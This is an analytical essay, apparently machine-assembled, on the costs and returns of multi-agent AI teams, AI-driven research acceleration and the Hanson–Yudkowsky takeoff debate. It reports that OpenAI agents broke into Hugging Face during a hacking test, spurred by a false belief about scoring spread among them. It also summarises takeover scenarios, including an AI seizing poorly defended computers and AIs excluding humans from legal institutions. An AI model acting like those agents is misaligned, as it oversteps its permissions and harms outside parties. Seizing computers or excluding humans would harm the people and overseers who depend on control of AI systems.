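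Tran and Kiela, who are at Stanford University, did this by limiting the total number of tokens available for reasoning. They used questions that require several facts to be combined, taken from two collections called FRAMES and MuSiQue, and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single agent had the whole budget to itself. Five kinds of team had to divide it:

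- In a *sequential* team, a planner split the question into steps, and each worker passed its result to the next.
- In a *subtask* team, workers answered separate parts of the question at the same time.
- In a *role* team, two agents tried to solve the whole question while a third collected facts and a fourth looked for pitfalls.
- In a *debate*, two agents answered independently and then criticised each other's answers.
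- In an *ensemble*, several agents answered independently and a judge chose one answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the models and both sets of questions.

| Token budget for reasoning | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask | Role | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
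| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team could reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent either performed best or statistically tied with the best system. It also used less of its token budget than the teams did. With 10,000 tokens, three of the team designs came within a percentage point of the single agent. The result is therefore better evidence that teams use small budgets inefficiently than that they always perform worse.

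On the harder questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong 124 times, while the reverse happened 72 times. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other possible answers, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed. But it also drifted away from the question. In 23 of its 124 losses, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but was lost before the final answer.

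Tran and Kiela also damaged the text the agents worked from. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but did not reverse it. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. This supports their explanation that teams become useful when one agent can no longer make good use of its context.

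*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a team with separate planning and execution roles. At equal cost, the team and the single agent differed by no more than chance could explain. When the team had two to three times as much compute as the single agent, both succeeded on 73.9% of tasks.

These comparisons may underrate newer teams, because the Stanford study used models from 2025 in fixed arrangements. Understanding AI reports Brown's explanation that such teams used to work badly because earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages, which Brown said was very difficult to get right.

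There is also some evidence that teams save money on longer jobs. *Evolving Agent Teams* also tested agents on speeding up software for an AI chip, the MI350X. After spending $300 each, a single agent had made the software 1.65 times as fast, and a team using the same model had made it 2.13 times as fast. The comparison covers only one program.

A team can also save money by using cheaper models for the easier work. Cursor's new team cost $5,153 when Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and the coding. It cost $1,339 when Opus only planned and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, wrote the code. Both versions passed every test. The saving came from cheaper tokens rather than fewer of them, and the workers' price mattered more than the planners' because the workers used most of the tokens in all of Cursor's runs.

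Whether a team of agents is cheaper than a single agent depends on the task. On short reasoning problems, a single agent usually does at least as well as a team on the same budget. A team is more likely to save money on a long job that produces measurable progress, or one where most of the work is easy enough for a cheap model.

### Whether a team can do what no single agent can

Park and colleagues provide the best evidence for this claim. They tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking computer games whose rules the player has to discover. The 25 public games have six to ten levels each. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a limited number of actions per level. Team members had no assigned roles but shared a log. Each had to choose a different approach at the start, and they were supposed to adopt another agent's method only after that method had produced a clearly better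 result.

The researchers ran each game 64 times with a single agent, 20 times with teams of three and 20 times with teams of five. Teams of three completed 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three agents working separately. Matching that result would have taken 13 separate agents. Teams of five completed 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents, and matching them would have taken 33.

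In the game LP85, single agents failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. A single agent that succeeded about 4.6% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing all 64 trials. But even at that rate, at least one of five agents working separately would succeed only 21% of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the teams' result.

More computation does not fully explain the teams' advantage either. The teams used almost twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but separate agents would have needed roughly four to five times as many tokens as the teams used to match the teams' success rate. Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual number of actions. On LP85 its success rate peaked at 10%, and on a second game, SB26, it never completed the final level, which the team completed in 15% of trials. However,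 when five agents had to share the actions normally allowed to one, they got no further than the first level of LP85 and did worse than a single agent with the same number of actions.

The overall gain came from only four games, since most of the others were too hard for Sonnet 4.6 with or without a team. Communication helped agents get further in 18 games and set them back in seven, though never by as much as a full level on average.

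Two longer tasks show how agents build on one another's work. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 within three hours, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working alone. One member of the winning team proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was too slow to benefit. A second member read the description and wrote a much faster version. A third then extended the rule to count contact with the sides of the rectangle.

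The second task was to make the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four agents using GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a team for 96 hours and produced a program of 1,957 bytes, while the best of four separate agents reached 3,160 bytes. The best earlier program by a human was 2,461 bytes. The team was behind for about the first hour, and took about 20 hours to pass the human result.

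In all three tasks, agents could measure their progress as they worked. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical computing tasks, agents received official scores only after they had finished. A single agent succeeded 52.5% of the time and a team of two 60.7%, but when two agents worked separately, at least one succeeded 62.4% of the time. The last figure favours the separate agents because it assumes that somebody can tell afterwards which answer is right. Still, the team had no clear advantage over the separate agents, as the model of successive stages would predict when agents cannot tell whether a stage is complete.

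Park and colleagues' results therefore support a limited version of the claim. With the same model and a practical budget, a team can finish tasks that its members almost never finish alone. A better model may remove the need for the team, though. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now easily does well on ARC-AGI-3. In principle, a single agent could also do the work of all five members in turn, if it had enough time and could use everything it had written. None of the experiments revealed a task that such an agent could not finish.

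### Why a larger team can do worse

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from Harvard University and the research laboratory of the Japanese company NTT, examined how team size affects what agents come to believe. A group of agents had to identify a national flag, but each saw only a small piece of it. In the main experiment on team size, all the agents used GPT-4o and exchanged guesses in pairs. Accuracy was highest with 16 agents and fell in larger groups.

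Small groups often agreed on the wrong country. Larger groups did this less often but were more likely to split between two answers. In one example using France's flag, a group of four agents did not have enough evidence to identify it, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag has similar colours.

Pavlova and Tanaka's explanation is that some agents see a piece of evidence that seems to settle the question and are then hard for the others to persuade. Suppose one piece in ten clearly points to the right country and one in fifty clearly points to a rival. A group of 16 has an 81% chance of including an agent convinced of the right country and a 28% chance of including one convinced of the rival. In a group of 64, the chances are over 99% and 73%, so the group probably includes both. Pavlova and Tanaka found that this alone would not lower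 average accuracy. In their model, accuracy falls only if undecided agents also lean towards one answer, which can spread the rival view when the two sides are about equally common.

The best team size of 16 is not a general rule. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their results directly to the teams that companies use. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the agents communicated. When eight agents could all see one another's guesses, changing the instructions for weighing those guesses raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. The game hides most of the flag from every agent, so it cannot show whether a team would beat one agent that saw the whole flag.

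The mechanism may still occur outside the game. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Pavlova and Tanaka cite an investigation that found a few agents had wrongly concluded that the scoring program would disqualify certain solutions. The belief spread over a message board and helped motivate the attack. Thousands of agents may be little better than one at catching a mistake if they all get it from the same message.

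Keeping several teams apart can limit this problem. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared separate agents, one big team and several smaller teams, all with the same total number of agents. The smaller teams did best. Collaboration improved the typical result, and having several teams gave more chances of an exceptionally good one. Identifying the best team still requires a checker. The evidence on large teams is also thin, since teams of more than ten agents worked on only four tasks, with one to five runs for each size.

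### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The largest published success by a team of agents came in September 2026, when OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a *singularity*, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that a singularity can form. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

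OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, the company's researchers set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and several related questions. They divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others the opposite.

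Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. During the run, they also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas in this way.

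That group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached the solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents therefore had a reliable way to confirm a correct answer, which many research problems lack. They also had human direction, working under OpenAI's mathematicians according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

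The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens per second, which is close to the standard speed of OpenAI's commercial models. Each would have sent a message about every 20 minutes, or once per roughly 48,000 tokens, so the agents spent most of their effort on their own work.

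OpenAI's executives said only that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

The run is strong evidence that a team can save time. One agent writing 41 tokens per second would need about 100 years to produce 130 billion tokens. Even at 750 tokens per second, the top speed OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would need five and a half years. A single agent might need far fewer tokens, because it would not duplicate other agents' work, but no available hardware would let it do the same amount of reasoning in four days.

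It is much less clear that the problem required a team. Understanding AI quotes Brown as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He mostly credited the power of the underlying model. He also said he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not run fewer agents for comparison, because running thousands of them is so expensive.

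Brown's remark deserves some weight because he works on agent teams and had little reason to play down their importance, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. It is also hard to divide the credit between the model's capability and the number of agents, since both may have been necessary. A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents, and a single agent using the stronger one might have needed many years.

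Other work on related problems supports Brown's emphasis on the model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, had solved three closely related problems with the help of a language model. Buckmaster said that a mathematician and a model could now do all this work in a month. But the pair had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, and their expertise replaced some of the searching that OpenAI's agents had to do.

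The Euler result comes closest to a smaller run, but it concerned a different problem, and its solution then helped the larger team. A proper comparison would use the same model and starting material with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and repeat each run several times to allow for luck. At Astra's public price, 1,000 agents working at the same rate for 88 hours would cost about $650,000 per run.

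## Whether AI research gains more from extra researchers or faster ones

An operator whose hardware can run 10,000 agents on a research problem could instead run fewer of them at a higher speed. Which choice produces more progress depends on how well researchers can work side by side. Economists have a model for this, in which the rate of progress grows as the number of researchers raised to a power:

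rate of progress = constant × *n*^λ

Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to *n*^λ, where *n* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is the *parallel-returns exponent*. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, twice as many make progress 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast, and ten times as many make it about four times as fast.

Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, and it usually lies between 0 and 1, according to Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, quoted in Understanding AI. Two groups may pursue the same idea, and then only the first to finish adds anything. Some researchers have to wait for other people's results before they can start. Everyone also spends time reading colleagues' work and fitting their own to it, which went badly for Cursor's old agent team. Instances of one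 model may duplicate work more than people do, because identical weights tend to produce similar ideas, but they should coordinate more easily. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that an AI researcher could write a plan and then copy itself, so that every copy already knew the plan.

Assuming a constant λ may even overstate the gain from extra researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that today's tools limit how much research effort can be used at once. Above that limit, extra researchers would add nothing until someone improved the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and combining their work. Software for running agent teams is one example.

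### What speed adds

Suppose that every researcher thinks *s* times faster and nothing else holds them up. The group now does in one day what used to take *s* days. It still duplicates work and waits for results, but it gets through those *s* times faster as well. The rate of progress becomes:

rate of progress = constant × *s* × *n*^λ

Progress therefore rises in proportion to researchers' speed, but less than proportionally with their number. If λ is 0.6, having 1,000 times as many researchers would produce 1,000^0.6, or about 63, times the progress. Making the original staff 63 times faster would achieve the same. Making them 1,000 times faster would produce 1,000 times the progress, even though they would do no more total thinking per day than the larger staff.

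Faster copies each use more hardware, so a fair comparison has to hold the hardware fixed. The table applies the formula to three ways of running Llama-405B on the 128-chip machine that Davies and colleagues modelled, with the progress of the 12,000 slow copies set to 1.

| λ | 1 copy at 776 tokens per second | 100 copies at 680 | 12,000 copies at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 1 |
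| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 1 |

A single copy at top speed is never the best choice. But if λ is 0.5 or 0.6, the hundred fast copies make more progress than the 12,000 slow ones, even though they write only a fifth as many tokens. The two groups make equal progress when λ is about 0.67. The ranking is the same for a company with a thousand such machines, because the extra machines multiply every figure in a row by the same amount. These figures assume an ideal machine and researchers who do nothing but think.

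### Estimates of λ for AI researchers

Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a range he considers very similar to economists' estimates for human teams. Understanding AI does not say which tasks or team sizes he used, so the range is hard to check. His explanation of λ suggests that researchers could measure it by comparing how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result. Larger teams usually finish sooner but spend more total hours. If ten agents finish in a quarter of the time one agent takes, λ is log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6, and the team has used 2.5 times as many agent-hours.

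Understanding AI suggests that λ could be higher for AI research, because Park and colleagues found that teams helped most on long tasks with measurable progress. Brown, OpenAI's specialist in agent teams, does not expect a 100-fold speedup in AI research soon but has not ruled out a threefold one. With λ at 0.6, a threefold speedup would require about six times as many researchers, and a 100-fold speedup about 2,200 times as many.

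Most forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research speeds itself up, assume a higher λ than Ord does. Eth and Davidson illustrate this process with a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers, who together write two papers a month. Output doubles when the number of researchers doubles, so λ is 1 in this model.

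Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder the improvements become. The first doubling of efficiency takes two months. If the second requires six papers and the third requires 18, those doublings take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second requires only three papers, it takes six weeks, and progress speeds up. If that pattern continued, progress would become infinite after eight months, so the model must fail before then.

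Eth and Davidson summarise the balance as *r*, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. They estimated *r* from the history of human research, where duplicated work and waiting had already slowed growing fields, so their estimate partly allows for a λ below 1.

A lower λ would matter more when a huge number of AI researchers first joined in. Eth and Davidson expect the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, but guess that this would cut the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two, a speedup of three to six times. This forecast is much more modest than their toy model. They also assume that developers would use gains in efficiency to run more copies rather than faster ones. With λ well below 1, using some of the gains for speed would produce more progress.

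Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make a stronger assumption. Their equation is:

*dA*/*dt* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, *dA*/*dt* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The rate of improvement is proportional to *E*^λ, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Averaging estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so doubling the labour multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^1.40, or about 2.6.

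| λ | Source | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ord, low estimate | 1.4 times the progress | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.7 | Ord, high estimate | 1.6 | 5 | 126 |
| 1 | Eth and Davidson's toy model | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1.4 | Chan and colleagues | 2.6 | 25 | about 16,000 |

The number of researchers in the last column is plausible. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of people. The 16,000-fold speedup is much harder to believe. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such equations only where growth was a few percent per year, and that the equations fail for enormous amounts of labour because some problems must be solved in sequence.

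A λ above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they hinder one another. This seems inconsistent with the paper's main text, which lists duplicated effort and the difficulty of dividing valuable research as reasons for diminishing returns. The high figure may come from the data, because Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published in each area, during years when compute was also growing quickly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could credit researchers with gains that came from compute, which would make *r* too high. It could inflate λ in the same way.

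In their model, *r* is λ/β, so their figures give about 1.4. When a field grows steadily, its history mainly shows the ratio of λ to β, not each one separately. If λ is really 0.6 instead of 1.40, the β that fits the same history is about 0.43, which leaves *r* at about 1.4. It would be misleading to lower λ to 0.6 without changing β, which would push *r* below 1 and make progress slow down.

Progress would then still accelerate, but more gradually. With Chan and colleagues' figures, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. With the lower pair, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speedup takes about three years. It also requires about 20 doublings instead of 8.5, so software must become a million times better instead of about 360 times. Physical limits must eventually stop the process,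 and they are much more likely to do so within a million-fold improvement than within a 360-fold one. It is also uncertain whether progress would accelerate at all, since the 90% ranges for *r* include values below 1 in two of the three areas.

### Naam's ladder of returns

Naam argues that all these models overestimate what extra AI researchers can contribute. He ranks the possible returns on a ladder, from the most generous to the least:

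| Kind of return | What more input achieves |
|---|---|
| Super-linear | Twice the input gives more than twice the output |
| Linear | Twice the input gives twice the output |
| Power law with an exponent below 1 | Doubling the output takes 4 times the input at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1 |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount |
| Sub-logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and output may reach a ceiling |

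Chan and colleagues' λ is super-linear, Eth and Davidson's is linear, and Ord's is a power law. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from large agent teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. If he is right about the pace of research, the feedback loop fails. With logarithmic returns, a group that doubled its pace by growing from 10 researchers to 100 would need 10,000 to double it again and 100 million to double it a third time. If each improvement took a fixed percentage more work than the last, improvements would soon become too hard for the group.

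But Naam's evidence is mostly about how hard a problem a team can solve, whereas λ describes how quickly a group makes progress. He draws this distinction himself but still plots the measured gains in what he calls intelligence against the gains that the models assume.

A team's score can level off while its speed keeps rising. Suppose each attempt takes an hour in the earlier example of an agent that succeeds 2% of the time. One agent needs 50 hours on average, while ten working separately need about five and a half, so λ is close to 1. But 200 agents are only slightly more likely than 100 to solve the problem within one hour (98% against 87%), so returns seem to diminish steeply. By then, the average wait is only slightly longer than one attempt, and only faster agents can shorten it much further. Anthropic's tests of larger teams fit this pattern because the smaller teams eventually caught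 up, so a comparison of final scores would miss most of what the extra agents contributed.

Naam's objection is stronger for ideas that no number of copies would find. He expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain itself, and he doubts that parallel agents are much help with those. The economists' model allows for problems getting harder, but it assumes that enough labour can always make up for this. Chan and colleagues concede that a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. They think this could make the feedback loop stronger than their model suggests, because each improvement in an AI's ability would add more than the same increase in the number of copies.

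OpenAI's experience suggests that good ideas are still scarce. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

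### Why experiments limit both

The formula for speed assumes that researchers are limited only by how fast they think. AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training and running models, which takes chips and time. If a thousand researchers share the chips that one used to have, each gets a thousandth of them. A single researcher who thinks a thousand times faster runs out of results to think about and has to wait for more.

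*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out this argument with a standard formula for two inputs that cannot fully replace each other. If thinking and experiments have equal weight, it is:

rate of progress = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs equal 1 today. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcer input limits the gain from adding more of the other. If ρ is −0.2 and the compute for experiments stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster.

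By the same formula, a shortage of experiments narrows the gap between the gains from faster researchers and the gains from more researchers. If λ is again 0.6, 1,000 times as many researchers are equivalent to 63 times as much thinking. Under the shortage, progress would be about five times faster with the extra researchers, and about ten times faster if the original staff thought 1,000 times faster. Without the shortage, it would be 63 times faster with the extra researchers and 1,000 times faster with the faster staff.

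Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software progress could not keep accelerating by itself if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow that much, since researchers can already predict some results from very small tests. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, though this helps less if developers use the freed compute to train larger models and then need larger tests.

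When experiments take a fixed time, extra researchers can help more than faster ones. If a researcher alternates between a day of thinking and a one-day experiment, thinking 1,000 times faster would only double the number of rounds, as Amdahl's formula predicts. If chips were plentiful, more researchers could run different experiments during the same day. Extra researchers would not shorten the wait for a full training run, which can last three months or more, though developers can keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

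### What OpenAI's records show

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam's most striking evidence for a bottleneck is that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Naam draws on OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* attributes the 124-fold figure to the same report and describes it as the rise in output for a typical research employee since December. The source of the 1.6-fold figure is less clear, because the report's text states only that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

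The two figures are a poor measure of λ. Taken literally, they would imply an exponent of about 0.1, far below Ord's range. But researchers had made little use of coding agents in December, so a 124-fold rise started from a very low base, and the people were working throughout. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 days for every day a person worked. Even if an agent's day were as good as a person's, total labour would have risen only about fourfold. The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress, because agents could help researchers choose better ones. However, OpenAI notes that its compute had grown too, so the agents may not account for all the extra experiments. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

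OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report in the same series, was published on 18 November. By then, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, though some of the rise may come from changes in the tasks researchers gave them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that agents' working time had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Infobae dates the start of that increase to May.

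The models improved much less dramatically. OpenAI measured their progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of an Epoch AI index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This is only weak evidence that the extra agents achieved little, because most of the period came before agent use surged and new models take months to train.

OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its people. The choices were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers would rather lose a given share of their colleagues than the same share of their compute.

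Evidence from Anthropic points to a larger acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The study found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics replied that the company's spending on compute had grown even faster. The doubling therefore does not show how much of the speedup came from more AI researchers, faster ones, or the chips they used for experiments.

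## One dominant system or many systems improving together

When AI speeds up research at one company, that company may pull away from its rivals, or the rivals may pick up the same advances a little later. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about which was more likely, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, or "foom", inside one AI. Hanson expected the gains to spread among many developers who trade with one another and copy one another's ideas.

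### Yudkowsky's case for one AI

Yudkowsky's main premise was that an AI that could rewrite its own program would use its gains to improve whatever had produced them. Human brains have improved technology for thousands of years, but technology has hardly changed the design of the brain. The difference is like that between spending the interest on a bond, which gives the same income every year, and reinvesting it, which gives compound growth.

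Yudkowsky used Intel as an example. He guessed that chips from ten years in the future would barely help its engineers, perhaps cutting the doubling time for computing power from 18 months to 17. If the engineers were instead programs running on the chips they designed, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half. If this continued, computing power would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky knew that physical limits would prevent this and called the scenario unrealistic, but he used it to show how much stronger the feedback is when the researchers themselves speed up.

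Yudkowsky concluded in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that self-improvement would either stall or accelerate too fast for people to follow. A pace in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. One reader objected that compound interest, Yudkowsky's own example, can run at any rate, so nothing separates slow growth from fast. The objection is a good one, because by Chan and colleagues' figures, AI research could keep accelerating and still take about 17 months to become ten times faster. Yudkowsky wrote later in the debate that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his argument.

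His second premise was a *hardware overhang*, a stock of existing chips large enough that a new AI method could immediately run at great scale. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make its planned changes. It might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent them. Even if 10,000 times the compute made it only ten times faster, the 50 years would become five, and every later improvement would apply to all the new machines.

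Yudkowsky also relied on serial speed. A two-gigahertz processor can carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week, which seems a short time to a person. Erdil's objection to comparing clock speeds applies here, because a language model running at 50 tokens per second uses about 40 million of those steps for each token. One copy therefore writes about 30 million tokens in a week. Yudkowsky suspected that a midsize cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* observed that compute has turned out to matter far more than his models implied.

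He did not expect many minds to make up for a lack of ability. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. By the same reasoning, a thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field are much less capable than one mind that has read them all and can connect their contents directly. He thought human evolution suggested that modest changes to a brain can produce very large gains.

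Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later took up the gradualist side, replied to the comparison with chimpanzees. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it could leave easy gains unused for millions of years. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities and should find such gains as they go. Christiano also expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Still, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

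### Hanson's case for shared gains

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood very early that computers could help people build better computer tools. Yet he lost most of his funding within a few years, and his team never became much more productive than others. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community.

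Yudkowsky answered that the feedback had been too weak in Engelbart's case. Better tools made Engelbart's engineers a little faster, but not enough to produce the next round of tools much sooner. This leaves open whether AI researchers would have strong enough feedback, which the estimates of *r* in the previous section are meant to measure.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether improvements would stay inside the AI that made them. Yudkowsky thought they would. He argued that if two AIs with different designs each saw an apple for the first time, they would store what they learned in different internal forms, and neither could use the other's. Improvements to their programs would be just as hard to exchange. Hanson replied that most new technologies start out in many incompatible versions and then converge on a standard. He added that commercial developers have good reasons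 to share parts, and that those who start from scratch usually lose to groups that build on common work.

Hanson also distinguished AI's *architecture*, its basic design, from its *content*, the many smaller pieces of knowledge and skill it contains. If progress came mainly from content, developers could buy and copy that content, and the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a long series of powerful ideas about architecture. Twenty ideas that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, but Hanson thought taking over the world would require more than 60 doublings.

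Yudkowsky thought that figure was too high for the early stages. He expected a hundredfold to millionfold improvement to take an AI from the critical point to advanced nanotechnology, which would give it power over the physical world. Hanson's twenty ideas would reach the top of that range. So the two disagreed about how much improvement one project needed as well as how much it could make alone.

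Hanson's later post *How Different AGI Software* reduced the dispute to whether AGI software would be unlike other software. If it followed the usual pattern, many teams at many firms would build it and share much of the work. His view gained some support in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published similar mathematical results within hours of each other. But people still supplied many of the important ideas at those companies, and a company's lead might grow faster once AI did nearly all the research.

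Sharing among AIs would not necessarily protect humans. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can upgrade a biological brain with an improved algorithm, and compared people in such an economy to a country that cannot adopt any new technology. AIs that could all cooperate might remove humans from the legal system. Hanson thought this would be hard to do safely, because the AIs would depend on the same property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves. His reply is weaker if AIs can exclude humans without putting one another at risk.

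### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Much of this argument is about which kind of advantage an AI would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation.
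- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Bostrom expected speed to help most with long chains of dependent steps, and a collective to help most with problems that can be split up. This is the distinction between serial speed and throughput, and an operator can already trade some of one for the other. Doing so does not make the model smarter; that takes further training or new ideas.

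Yudkowsky was mostly predicting quality superintelligence, and his chimpanzee example is only about quality. Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so all three might achieve the same things in the end, though they could take very different amounts of time. *From AGI to ASI* defines superintelligence by comparison with large organisations of people, so even a single system would have to outperform a collective to qualify.

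### Services and networks of agents

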